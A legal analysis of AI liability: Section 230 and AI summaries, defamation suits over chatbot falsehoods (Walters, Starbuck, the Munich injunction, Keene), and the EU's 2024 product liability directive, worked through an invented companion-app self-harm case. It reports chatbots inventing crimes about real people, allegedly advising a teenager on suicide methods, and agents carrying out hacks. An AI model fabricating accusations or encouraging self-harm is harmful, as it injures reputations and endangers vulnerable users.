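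Sixteen days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas. Teenagers will generally be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta will also strengthen its age checks, and an independent auditor will review its compliance, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta will pay about $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and together pay a matching amount, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours (Ruwitch, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal does not end private suits. The states obtained default time limits by agreement, although the judge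 had held that private plaintiffs could not sue over the lack of such limits.

Meta's main argument on appeal is that strangers made the videos and posts that held the woman's attention. OpenAI cannot make that argument because ChatGPT writes every reply itself, so in this respect the chatbot plaintiffs are better placed than those suing Meta. Kuhl's ruling also helps the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco, because it shows that a negligence claim over design can survive even if the judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product. Now that Meta has agreed to limit teenagers' hours and check ages more strictly, other companies will find it harder to call such measures impractical.

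The rest applies less well to chatbots. The Los Angeles plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which work the same way whatever the video shows. ChatGPT's memory and constant availability are comparable, but its alleged advice to Adam Raine about suicide methods is not. A claim over that advice escapes Section 230 only if the court accepts that OpenAI wrote it. The largest sums went to states suing mainly under consumer protection laws, which don't require them to prove that a feature injured a particular child, as a bereaved family must. None of these outcomes binds a court in a chatbot case, and the one private verdict is under appeal. Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA* reports that a second test trial has begun, against Meta and Snap.

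### Search summaries, quotations, edited images and hosted bots

*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the status under Section 230 of AI features that transform or summarise content as unsettled in the courts. The material-contribution test still gives fairly clear answers for some of these features.

Suppose a search engine's generated summary wrongly tells readers that a dentist lost her licence. If the summary faithfully repeats a mistake in the linked newspaper story, the search company can argue that its rewording added nothing unlawful. If the story was about a different dentist with the same name, the model created the falsehood by confusing the two, and the company should have no immunity. A Munich court has ruled on similar summaries, Google's AI Overviews, but Section 230 does not apply in Germany. The law firm Crowell &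 Moring thinks that a summary of users' reviews may also count as new content. That seems right when the summary makes a claim that no reviewer made.

A chatbot that finds a web page and quotes it word for word has a much better claim to immunity. Goldman reads *Bouck* as leaving room for verbatim copying. Choosing which passage to show is also what publishers do, and in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) a federal appeals court in New York protected software that suggested Hamas content to users. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a "blackout challenge" video to a child. A company might therefore be immune for a quotation in New York but not in Philadelphia. In either place, it remains responsible for anything the model adds, such as a sentence calling the quoted method safe.

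With image editing, immunity depends on what the edit contributes. A tool that crops or brightens a photograph leaves it as the user's content. A tool that undresses the person in it creates the nude body, which is the unlawful part. The company can argue that the user supplied both the photograph and the idea, and the argument from user control is most persuasive here. But the statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible in part, and an editor who deletes the word "not" at a user's request has still helped create the altered statement. If a court did grant immunity, a victim suing in the Ninth Circuit could not avoid it by bringing a state-law claim over the use of her likeness. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs tried that, and Seeborg held that the statute's exception for intellectual property covers only federal rights.

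If an online marketplace lists a companion bot that another company runs on its own model, the marketplace is in the same position as America Online in *Zeran*. Someone else provided the bot's words, so claims based on those words fail even if the marketplace ignored repeated warnings that the bot encouraged suicide. A host with that protection has little legal reason to check what it lists. Character.AI is different because its own model writes the replies, even though users invent many of the characters.

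A deployer that buys access to a developer's model might try the same defence. FoloToy could argue that OpenAI's model provided the words its bear spoke, and that the toy was an intermediary that only relayed them. The argument is untested, and it gets weaker the more a deployer shapes the bot's replies through its system prompt. If it succeeded, people could bring claims over the words only against the developer, whose model composed them.

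## False statements about real people

A company may be liable for its model's false accusations if a court treats it as the author of the model's output, as Judge Seeborg held Meta was of its generated advertisements. The usual claim is defamation, because American product liability law seldom covers harm to reputation and the EU's product liability directive excludes it. In the United States, defamation usually depends on what the publisher knew or should have known, a test that is hard to apply when nobody at the company wrote or read the statement. A German court avoided this problem by granting a remedy that does not require fault.

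### What a plaintiff must prove

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court lists five elements of defamation: the statement must be defamatory, meaning that it would damage a reputation; the defendant must have published it to a third party; it must refer to the plaintiff; the third party must be able to understand its defamatory meaning; and the plaintiff must suffer injury. A single reader is enough for publication, so a chatbot's answer to one user counts. Delaware plaintiffs don't have to prove financial loss for certain kinds of accusation. Tennessee always requires proof of damage, but accepts emotional distress as evidence of it.

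The First Amendment also requires plaintiffs to prove fault, and the standard depends on who is suing. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence of this must be clear and convincing. A private person suing over a matter of public concern needs to prove only negligence and actual injury, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work.

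Both standards concern what people thought and did. In a newspaper case, the plaintiff asks what the reporter and editor knew. A company's general knowledge is not enough, because a public figure must prove that the individuals responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. With a chatbot, the people to examine are those who designed the system and those who heard about a false statement and let the system go on making it. Mark Walters mainly blamed the design, while Robby Starbuck relies heavily on his complaints to Google.

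### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT told him that the suit accused Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and gun-rights advocate, of embezzlement, but it had made up the accusation. Riehl realised this within 90 minutes and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. On 19 May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ended the case without a trial.

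Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, identifies three independent grounds for the decision in that case. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. She also found neither negligence nor actual malice, and no damages that Walters could recover.

Her first ground depended heavily on the reader. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that the lawsuit was filed after ChatGPT's training data ended, that Riehl had seen the program produce "flat-out fictional responses" before, and that it had warned him repeatedly that it could be wrong. OpenAI would have had a much harder case if the reader had known less or had passed the accusation on.

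To show negligence, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others". According to the ABA Journal, the judge answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, and cited an expert's opinion that OpenAI led the industry in reducing them. Thyagarajan (2025) reports in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* that she thought Walters was really asking for strict liability.

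That is a fair answer to an argument that condemns every chatbot, including the most careful one, but a weaker answer to a plaintiff who names a particular precaution. Being ahead of the industry does not settle whether that precaution was required, since Hand held in the tugboat case that a whole trade may lag in adopting precautions.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, first complained publicly in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard falsely tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee wrote to him the same day, but two months later she told him that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He or his lawyers wrote to the company again on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements, from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Google's AI output allegedly included claims that he had raped a minor, taken part in the Capitol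 riot of January 2021 and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true.

Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026. Google had not relied on Section 230, and it accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. It argued that Starbuck had not shown publication, actual malice or damage. The judge decided each point under Delaware's standard, which requires only that success be possible, a lower bar than in federal court.

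Some of the allegations that passed this test look weak. Starbuck says that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. The judge would not rule out that the AI had access to such facts and reported them accurately. But a chatbot can make up a precise figure or an admission just as it can make up a criminal conviction, and Google's records should quickly show whether the figure and the bias are real.

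The letters to Google's legal department are better evidence, because every statement in the suit came after them, but nobody has shown the judge what was in them. If they were complaints about invented assault allegations, Google could not have learned from them about a shooting that its AI had not yet invented. Starbuck may therefore have to prove that it is enough for Google to have known its AI tended to make up crimes about him, which is harder than proving that Google ignored a complaint about one false sentence.

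Starbuck had brought a similar suit against Meta, and the two sides settled it in August 2025. He then advised Meta on AI bias.

### The Munich injunction

The German case began with a search for a Munich publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview answered "Yes", listed signs of the supposed fraud, including subscription traps, and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publisher.

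The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. Eight days after the first complaint, the search still returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, in case 26 O 869/26, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I (2026)) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. As Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to other people's wrongs, liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious one. The court instead treated Google as the direct wrongdoer, because the overview drew connections that none of the linked pages made and only Google controlled the algorithms.

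The judges refused Google a search engine's usual protection for two reasons. First, the internet would be unusable without search engines, but people can manage without AI summaries. Second, if Google were liable only for obvious errors, the publishers might have had no one to sue, since the linked websites had never made the accusation.

The publishers sought only an order, and German law lets a person stop an unlawful intrusion without proving fault. Damages would normally require fault. Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and the court gave little weight to Google's freedom of opinion because the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

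The injunction is provisional, and Google has said it will appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Vetrugno lists rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that point the same way on various legal grounds. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the issue first.

### What a warning is worth

In Georgia, OpenAI's warnings helped to show that Riehl could not reasonably have believed the output, and the judge also held that they ruled out actual malice. In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is not excused because readers could disprove it with further research. German press law already applies this rule to front-page headlines, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that an overview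 would be much less useful if readers had to check every link themselves.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Riehl had received repeated warnings, whereas the Munich judges found no hint in the overview that it might be unreliable. More importantly, Cason considered how a reader in Riehl's position, with his experience of ChatGPT, would understand the text, while the Munich court considered how an ordinary person reading the page would.

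In *Keene v. Google*, a federal judge in Illinois took an approach close to Munich's. James Keene once helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in prison, a story that became the television series *Black Bird*. Google's AI Overviews allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain this claim. Judge Thomas Durkin let the case proceed in September 2026, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). He distinguished *Walters* because someone searching for Keene's net worth wants facts, not "AI work product", and he thought that citing a source makes a summary look more reliable. He and Adams both put off deciding what effect a disclaimer has, because neither could tell from the complaint whether readers had seen one.

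A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, argues that the *Walters* outcome gives companies a reason to disclose their products' faults. It does, but a company that can escape liability by warning users has less reason to fix those faults. A notice that any answer may be wrong doesn't help readers identify the wrong ones, and the person harmed has usually never seen the notice.

### Volokh's two routes to liability

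Eugene Volokh, the law professor who objects to immunity for AI libel, worked out a theory of liability before any of these rulings. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he accepts that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the *New York Times*. But the *Times* is liable for libel when it is at fault, and he looks for equivalent fault in an AI company.

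His first route, notice, applies when someone tells the company that its model is making a specific false accusation and the company does nothing. From then on, its staff know that the statement is false, or are reckless about whether it is, so even a public figure can sue over later repetitions. A second Jotwell review calls this "notice-and-blocking".

The second route is negligent design, which is open to private plaintiffs even if nobody warned the company. Volokh borrows the design test from product liability. The Munich court suggested an obvious precaution, which is for Google to compare its overviews with the pages they were based on. That check would probably have caught both the Munich error and Keene's, because the cited pages did not support the accusations. It would help less with a chatbot that answers from its training alone, with no page to compare.

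Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, also worries that judges and juries would have to decide which designs are feasible. On The Volokh Conspiracy, he adds that jurors might side with an injured individual and call even the best design unreasonable because it still let some falsehoods through. Both problems already exist in cases about cars and medicines. Liability based on notice largely avoids them, since a jury can understand without an expert that a letter was ignored.

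### Whether blocking a name is reasonable

Notifying the company helps only if it can act, and the crudest response is to stop the model answering whenever the name comes up. In an invented example, a model gives 100,000 answers a year that mention a common name, and 2,000 of them concern the man who complained. Twenty of those 2,000 falsely call him a murderer. Another 480 of the 100,000 correctly accuse someone, usually a namesake, of a serious crime. A filter that withholds such accusations unless a source supports them might stop nine in ten of the false ones and one in ten of the true ones. The second row's assumption that a quarter of the falsehoods repeat the original wording is also invented.

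| Response to the complaint | False accusations stopped | Proper answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the name | 20 | 99,980 |
| Block the exact sentence | 5 | 0 |
| Withhold unsupported accusations of serious crime | 18 | 48 |

The name block stops about 5,000 proper answers for each falsehood it prevents, so failing to adopt one would hardly be negligent. Even if nobody else had the name, it would block 1,980 proper answers to stop 20 false ones. For an activist like Starbuck, the blocked answers would include lawful criticism of his campaigns, and he could stop the model from discussing him by complaining. A block may even hurt the person it protects. Keene sells a memoir and the Munich publisher sells magazines online, so both could lose sales if the model can't mention them.

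Blocking a single statement would be too narrow a fix for Starbuck, who complains of 22, ranging from stolen military honours to the shooting. It might have been enough for one of the claims about Keene. In June 2025 he complained that an overview described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. His amended complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that the same statement appeared again on 15 June 2026. If so, Google will have difficulty arguing that no practical fix existed.

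The filter in the last row fits both men better, but someone has to decide what counts as support. A man who was convicted of fraud can also complain. The company owes him nothing if the report is true, but doing what he asks may cost it less than checking.

A search engine has the easier option of dropping the overview for that search and leaving the links. It can also correct the text. By the time of the Munich hearing, Google's overview told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which serves the publisher better than showing no overview. The court still granted the injunction because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and, by its own account, could not be sure that the old text would never return.

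## Liability in the European Union

American courts still decide case by case whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question in legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The 27 member states must each write the directive into national law and may depart from it only where it allows them to. The adopted text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), has 64 recitals, several of which deal with AI. Recitals create no rights or duties by themselves, but judges use them to interpret the articles.

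An invented case shows how the rules work. In January 2027 a Berlin company launches a free companion app. Its characters run on a model that the company licenses from an American developer and accesses through an API. Jana, who is 17, talks to one character every evening for two months and often says that she wants to hurt herself. The character sympathises and keeps the conversation going. The app has no safeguard to detect these messages or direct her to help. She injures herself badly and spends three weeks in hospital, where doctors diagnose a depressive disorder that they think the conversations made worse.

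### Software is a product but information is not

Article 4 defines a product as any movable thing, including electricity, raw materials and software. Recital 13 covers software whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a service, and treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product supplied free of charge also counts, as long as the supply is part of a business. The Berlin company therefore can't argue that it merely provides a service, or that Jana never paid.

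The developer can still argue that the claimant was harmed by information, which Recital 13 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive excludes from the product liability rules, giving the content of e-books and media files as examples. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, which caused a toxic reaction in one reader. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as American judges had held for a mushroom encyclopedia.

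Jana's claim mostly avoids this problem, because she complains that the app lacked a function. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose is the harder case, though the recitals favour the victim more than *Garcia* does. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and under recital 32 a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A generated answer seems closer to behaviour than to the content of a file, since no file contained it until the model ran, but no court has yet ruled on this.

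### Which losses the directive covers

Article 6 contains a closed list of the kinds of damage that give a right to compensation.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| A psychological condition that doctors recognise | Yes |
| Distress without a medical condition | Not by itself |
| Damage to property used privately, or for both private and work purposes | Yes, but not damage to the defective product itself |
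| Private files that an AI agent destroys | Yes, if getting them back costs money |
| Files used even partly for work | No |
| Savings sent to a fraudster | No |
| Damaged reputation, loss of privacy or discrimination | No |

Jana can claim for both her injury and her depressive disorder. Recital 21 requires a psychological condition to affect the victim's general state of health and to be one that could need treatment, so a user who only grieves when a company retires a favourite character would receive no compensation. Jana can recover her medical costs and lost earnings in full. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, as does any claim by her parents for their own suffering.

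Only people can claim, so a company whose records an AI agent deletes cannot. Member states may not cap a manufacturer's liability. Victims of property damage also no longer have to bear €500 of the loss themselves, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

Under the directive, someone whose face appears in a deepfake nude image cannot claim for the humiliation or the breach of privacy, but if the images make her ill, she can claim for the illness and the resulting losses.

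### Defect without an alternative design

Under Article 7 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so it doesn't matter what a particular user thought the app would do. Even if everyone had grown used to dangerous chatbots, a court could decide that they were entitled to safer ones.

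The article does not require the claimant to propose a reasonable alternative design, but when judges decide what the public may expect, they often ask what the maker could have done. In a 2009 case about car airbags that inflated when they shouldn't have, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered which safer designs were technically possible. Jana could easily name an alternative, since a crisis notice is cheap and common. The European test helps claimants more when something is plainly wrong but nobody can say exactly what would have fixed it, as with a model that flatters its users.

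Article 7 also contains a list of circumstances that courts must consider. Four of them matter for chatbots:

- how the company presents the product, which would include advertising the app as a friend for lonely people
- reasonably foreseeable use, which under recital 31 extends to the predictable behaviour of children
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after release
- the needs of the particular users for whom the company intends the product

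Recital 31 also rules out the defence that a warning made a dangerous product safe, so the Berlin company could not rely on a line in its terms saying that characters are not therapists. A term restricting the app to adults would help only a little if teenagers could easily sign up.

Under the article, a product is not defective solely because a better product or an update exists or comes out later. If the Berlin company adds a crisis notice in April, the update alone doesn't prove that the app was defective in March. But a judge could weigh the update with the other evidence, because the directive doesn't make it inadmissible, whereas the American federal rule on later safety measures often would.

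Under Article 7, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. Moderation filters sold to app makers might fall into this group. Such a filter's only purpose is to block dangerous messages, so letting them through is a much more serious failing than it would be in a general-purpose model.

### From the model's developer to the shop

The Berlin company is liable as the manufacturer of the app, including for defects in the components it builds in, so it can't defend itself by blaming the model. The American developer is also liable if its model is a defective component that made the app defective. Components include intangible items and digital services without which the product couldn't perform a function, which should cover a model that the app reaches through an API.

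The developer has a defence similar to the American rule on component parts. It escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the app maker's instructions. If the model normally responds to talk of self-harm by suggesting a crisis line, but the Berlin company's system prompt orders the characters never to break role, the developer should win. If the model sympathises and carries on the same way without that prompt, Jana has a good argument that the component itself was defective.

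A European victim may struggle to enforce a judgment against a manufacturer abroad. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and any authorised representative in the EU are also liable. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The directive defines a representative broadly enough that one appointed under the AI Act could be sued in a product claim.

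Other businesses could be liable for a talking toy such as FoloToy's bear, which is made for a Singapore firm. If the toy had no importer or representative in the EU, the company that stored and dispatched it would be liable. If nobody else in the EU can be identified, the shop becomes liable unless it names a responsible firm or its own supplier within a month of the victim's request.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the level of risk. Chai's fine-tuning, which turned a general model into a chatbot that acts like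 a possessive girlfriend, would probably meet both conditions.

A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification didn't affect. This defence works for a refurbished washing machine whose original motor was defective, but it works badly for a fine-tuned model unless the modifier can show that the original model failed in the same way.

Liability is less clear when a customer adapts a model with the developer's own fine-tuning tool. A modification that the developer authorises or consents to remains within its control, so the developer could still be liable for the result. Under Recital 18, however, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible. A contract that expressly permits the customer's project looks more like consent than offering a tool to everyone does.

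### The exception for open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. EleutherAI's release of GPT-J would very likely qualify for this exemption. If a company then builds the model into a commercial app, recital 15 makes the company, not the original developers, liable for the model's defects. In a case like Pierre's, his widow could sue Chai under these rules for any defect in the app, including defects in GPT-J, but could not sue EleutherAI.

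A business that publishes its model's weights may not get the same protection. Under Recital 14, software is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It remains unclear whether a free download that brings in customers for a paid service is commercial. Januschewsky, who makes software himself, suspects that the business setting matters more than the price. Recital 14 also describes open-source software as software whose source code is public and which anyone may modify and redistribute. A model whose licence forbids certain uses may not meet that description, even if the weights are free.

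### Evidence and presumptions

Jana has her side of the conversations, but the Berlin company has the logs, the system prompt and any safety tests. Many European countries give claimants much less access to an opponent's documents than American courts do. But under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. They can also order a company to present technical evidence in an understandable form, and under recital 42 a company may have to compile new documents.

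Disclosure could produce evidence like the moderation scores in *Raine*. The duty applies to both sides, so the company may ask for Jana's medical records or her conversations with other people. It covers only the parties to the case, and recital 43 leaves evidence held by anyone else to national rules. If Jana sues only the Berlin company, she may never see the developer's test results, which is a good reason to sue the developer too.

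Jana must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 helps her with several presumptions, which the defendant may rebut.

A court must presume that the product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as the court requires, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A chatbot character that offers sympathy when it should offer help is not obviously malfunctioning in that sense, since the company can argue that it worked as designed.

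Once a claimant has established the defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". Crisis safeguards are meant to prevent self-harm, so the wording fits Jana's case well. Recital 47 sets a slightly different condition, that the defect typically causes such damage, judged mainly from similar cases. There are few similar cases so far, and the company will say that most teenagers who hurt themselves have never used a companion app. That shows that self-harm has other causes, but not what happens when an app talks to a suicidal user for two months without a safeguard.

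The most important presumption for AI covers cases where proof is excessively difficult because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why it makes proof difficult.

How much the presumption helps depends on the standard of proof a country normally requires. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a safeguard would have prevented Jana's injury. In a country that normally requires a high degree of probability, she would lose without the presumption and win with it, unless the company rebutted it. The presumption may not help the ten families in the earlier example, whose relatives each had a 40 per cent chance of surviving with the safeguard. The directive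 doesn't define "likely", and if it means more likely than not, the families still wouldn't meet the requirement.

Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Sweden and Finland have dropped the word "excessive" from their draft laws, which would make the presumption easier to use there. The directive does not expressly allow states to change this threshold, so the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether they can.

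### Defences while the company keeps control

A manufacturer of an ordinary product can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product left the factory. Article 11 removes this defence where the defect comes from software, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, if these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so a company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can rarely use the defence. If the Berlin company's app was safe in January and a new version of the model made it dangerous in March, the company is still liable.

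The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, and it does not hold a manufacturer liable when a customer fails to install one. A developer that sells open weights for download could therefore publish a corrected version and argue that it was no longer responsible for the defective copy, but the argument would be weak if the developer had told nobody about the fault.

Companies may rely more on the "development risk" defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The court considers the most advanced knowledge available, including anything learned while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a chatbot company can't rely only on what researchers knew on launch day. Since OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that safety training can weaken in long conversations, a company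 launching a companion app in 2027 can't claim that this weakness was undiscoverable.

The defence also depends on whether a defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed. Developers know that their models sometimes give harmful answers, even if they often can't predict which questions will produce them. A company that knows of a type of failure but has no reliable remedy doesn't fit the wording of the defence.

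Member states may keep existing laws that deny this defence, or deny it for particular categories of product if they notify the European Commission and meet certain conditions. Finland is denying the defence altogether, as it did under the old rules, while Germany is keeping it for all products except genetically engineered ones, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

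Obeying the law is a defence only when the legal requirement itself caused the defect, so a company cannot avoid liability for an unsafe chatbot merely by showing that it met every rule.

### How the loss falls

Manufacturers liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so if Jana's loss is €100,000 and both the app and the model are defective, she can claim the full amount from either company. If only the app is defective, the model's developer owes nothing and Jana depends on what the Berlin company can pay. The two companies will therefore mostly argue about whether the model was a defective component.

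Jana's own fault can reduce or even eliminate her compensation. National courts will decide whether a distressed 17-year-old's self-inflicted injury counts as fault. If the court reduced the award by a fifth, she could still collect the remaining €80,000 from either company.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not fall because a third party also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of a criminal who exploits a security flaw. A person shot by a chatbot user would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect helped cause the shooting. If they did, the manufacturer could not reduce the award by blaming the shooter, though it could in many American states.

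No contract can limit the victim's claim, so a cap in the app's terms of service does not limit what Jana can recover. The companies can still divide the loss between themselves under national law. A small software firm may agree with a manufacturer that builds in its component that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from it. The directive does not address whether a large developer could obtain the same promise.

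Victims have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom they could hold liable. The right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

### The position in December 2026

The new rules apply from 9 December 2026, the deadline for national legislation. The directive originally covered products marketed after that date, while its 1985 predecessor covered only those marketed before it. Neither would have covered a product launched that day, so a correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

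Not all states will be ready. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026, according to Reed Smith. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria is almost certain to be late. Its justice ministry finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December, Januschewsky reports.

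The available counts for other countries are older. Neither Faegre Drinker's June survey nor Reed Smith's August survey showed public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta or Spain. Such lists quickly go out of date. Lithuania's parliament passed the law on 25 June, the day after Faegre Drinker listed it among the countries that were behind.

A state's delay in transposing the directive is a problem for victims, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. An Austrian user harmed by a new app could not simply cite Article 10 against its maker. Austrian judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the victim might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

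The 1985 rules still apply to products marketed before 9 December 2026, even if the injury happens years later. Those rules don't mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether they covered it. ChatGPT, for example, reached Europe long before the cut-off, so OpenAI could argue that the old rules govern it indefinitely.

Updates may affect when an AI system counts as placed on the market. Under recital 40, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, and the modified product then counts as newly marketed when the change happens. Replacing the model behind a chatbot could well qualify. But the change must also go beyond what the original risk assessment foresaw, and a company that planned from the start to upgrade its model every few months could argue that it foresaw every upgrade. A court might be reluctant to accept this, since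 companies could then gain longer protection by writing vaguer risk assessments. It is also unclear whether the marketing date differs for each new user. For physical goods, EU practice applies the date to each unit, not to the product line, but a service that everyone uses on the same servers has no obvious unit.

### Breach of the AI Act as evidence

The AI Act regulates companies and provides for fines, but it doesn't compensate injured people. A breach of the Act can, though, help a victim in a product liability claim. Under the 2024 Product Liability Directive, courts must consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. They must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Recital 46 of the Directive gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging equipment.

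This route is less useful to Jana than it sounds. The act places its most detailed duties, including risk management and logging, on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components, and a companion app is not normally one of them. The 2026 amendment, known as the AI omnibus, cut back the act and delayed a core part of it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The delayed part is the high-risk duties. Nobody can breach a duty before it applies, so the delay also postpones the presumption of defect that a breach would create.

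Some of the act's other rules apply to any chatbot. A company must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine. If the Berlin company's characters claimed to be human, Jana could cite the breach, but the company would argue that the rule is meant to prevent deception, not self-harm. The act also prohibits systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause them significant harm. That rule covers the kind of harm Jana suffered, but she would have to prove that the app materially distorted her behaviour, which is harder than proving that it lacked a crisis notice.

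The omnibus deal's ban on nudification tools could help a deepfake victim who becomes ill. If courts treat the ban as a product safety requirement, she could argue that a tool that breaches it should be presumed defective.

Regulators can also uncover evidence that victims could not obtain themselves. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. Courts may consider a recall or other safety intervention by an authority, but it doesn't create a presumption of defect.

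### What remains for national fault law

The directive leaves claims for discrimination, damaged reputation, purely financial loss and harm to businesses to national law, which is usually based on fault. National law also governs claims against someone who merely uses an AI system, such as a school that gives pupils an unsuitable chatbot. People whose personal data a company mishandles can still sue under EU data protection law.

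A victim who sues for fault gets none of the presumptions in Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill part of that gap. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output, but the victim would still have had to prove the fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

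National rules vary widely. In Germany, a person who breaches a statute designed to protect others can owe damages even for purely financial loss. If courts held that parts of the AI Act were such statutes, a rejected job applicant or a fraud victim could base a fault claim on a breach. German law also allows an injunction without proof of fault, as in the Munich case against Google. Denmark plans to keep its rule that a distributor must prove it was not at fault once the victim has shown the defect, the damage and the link between them.

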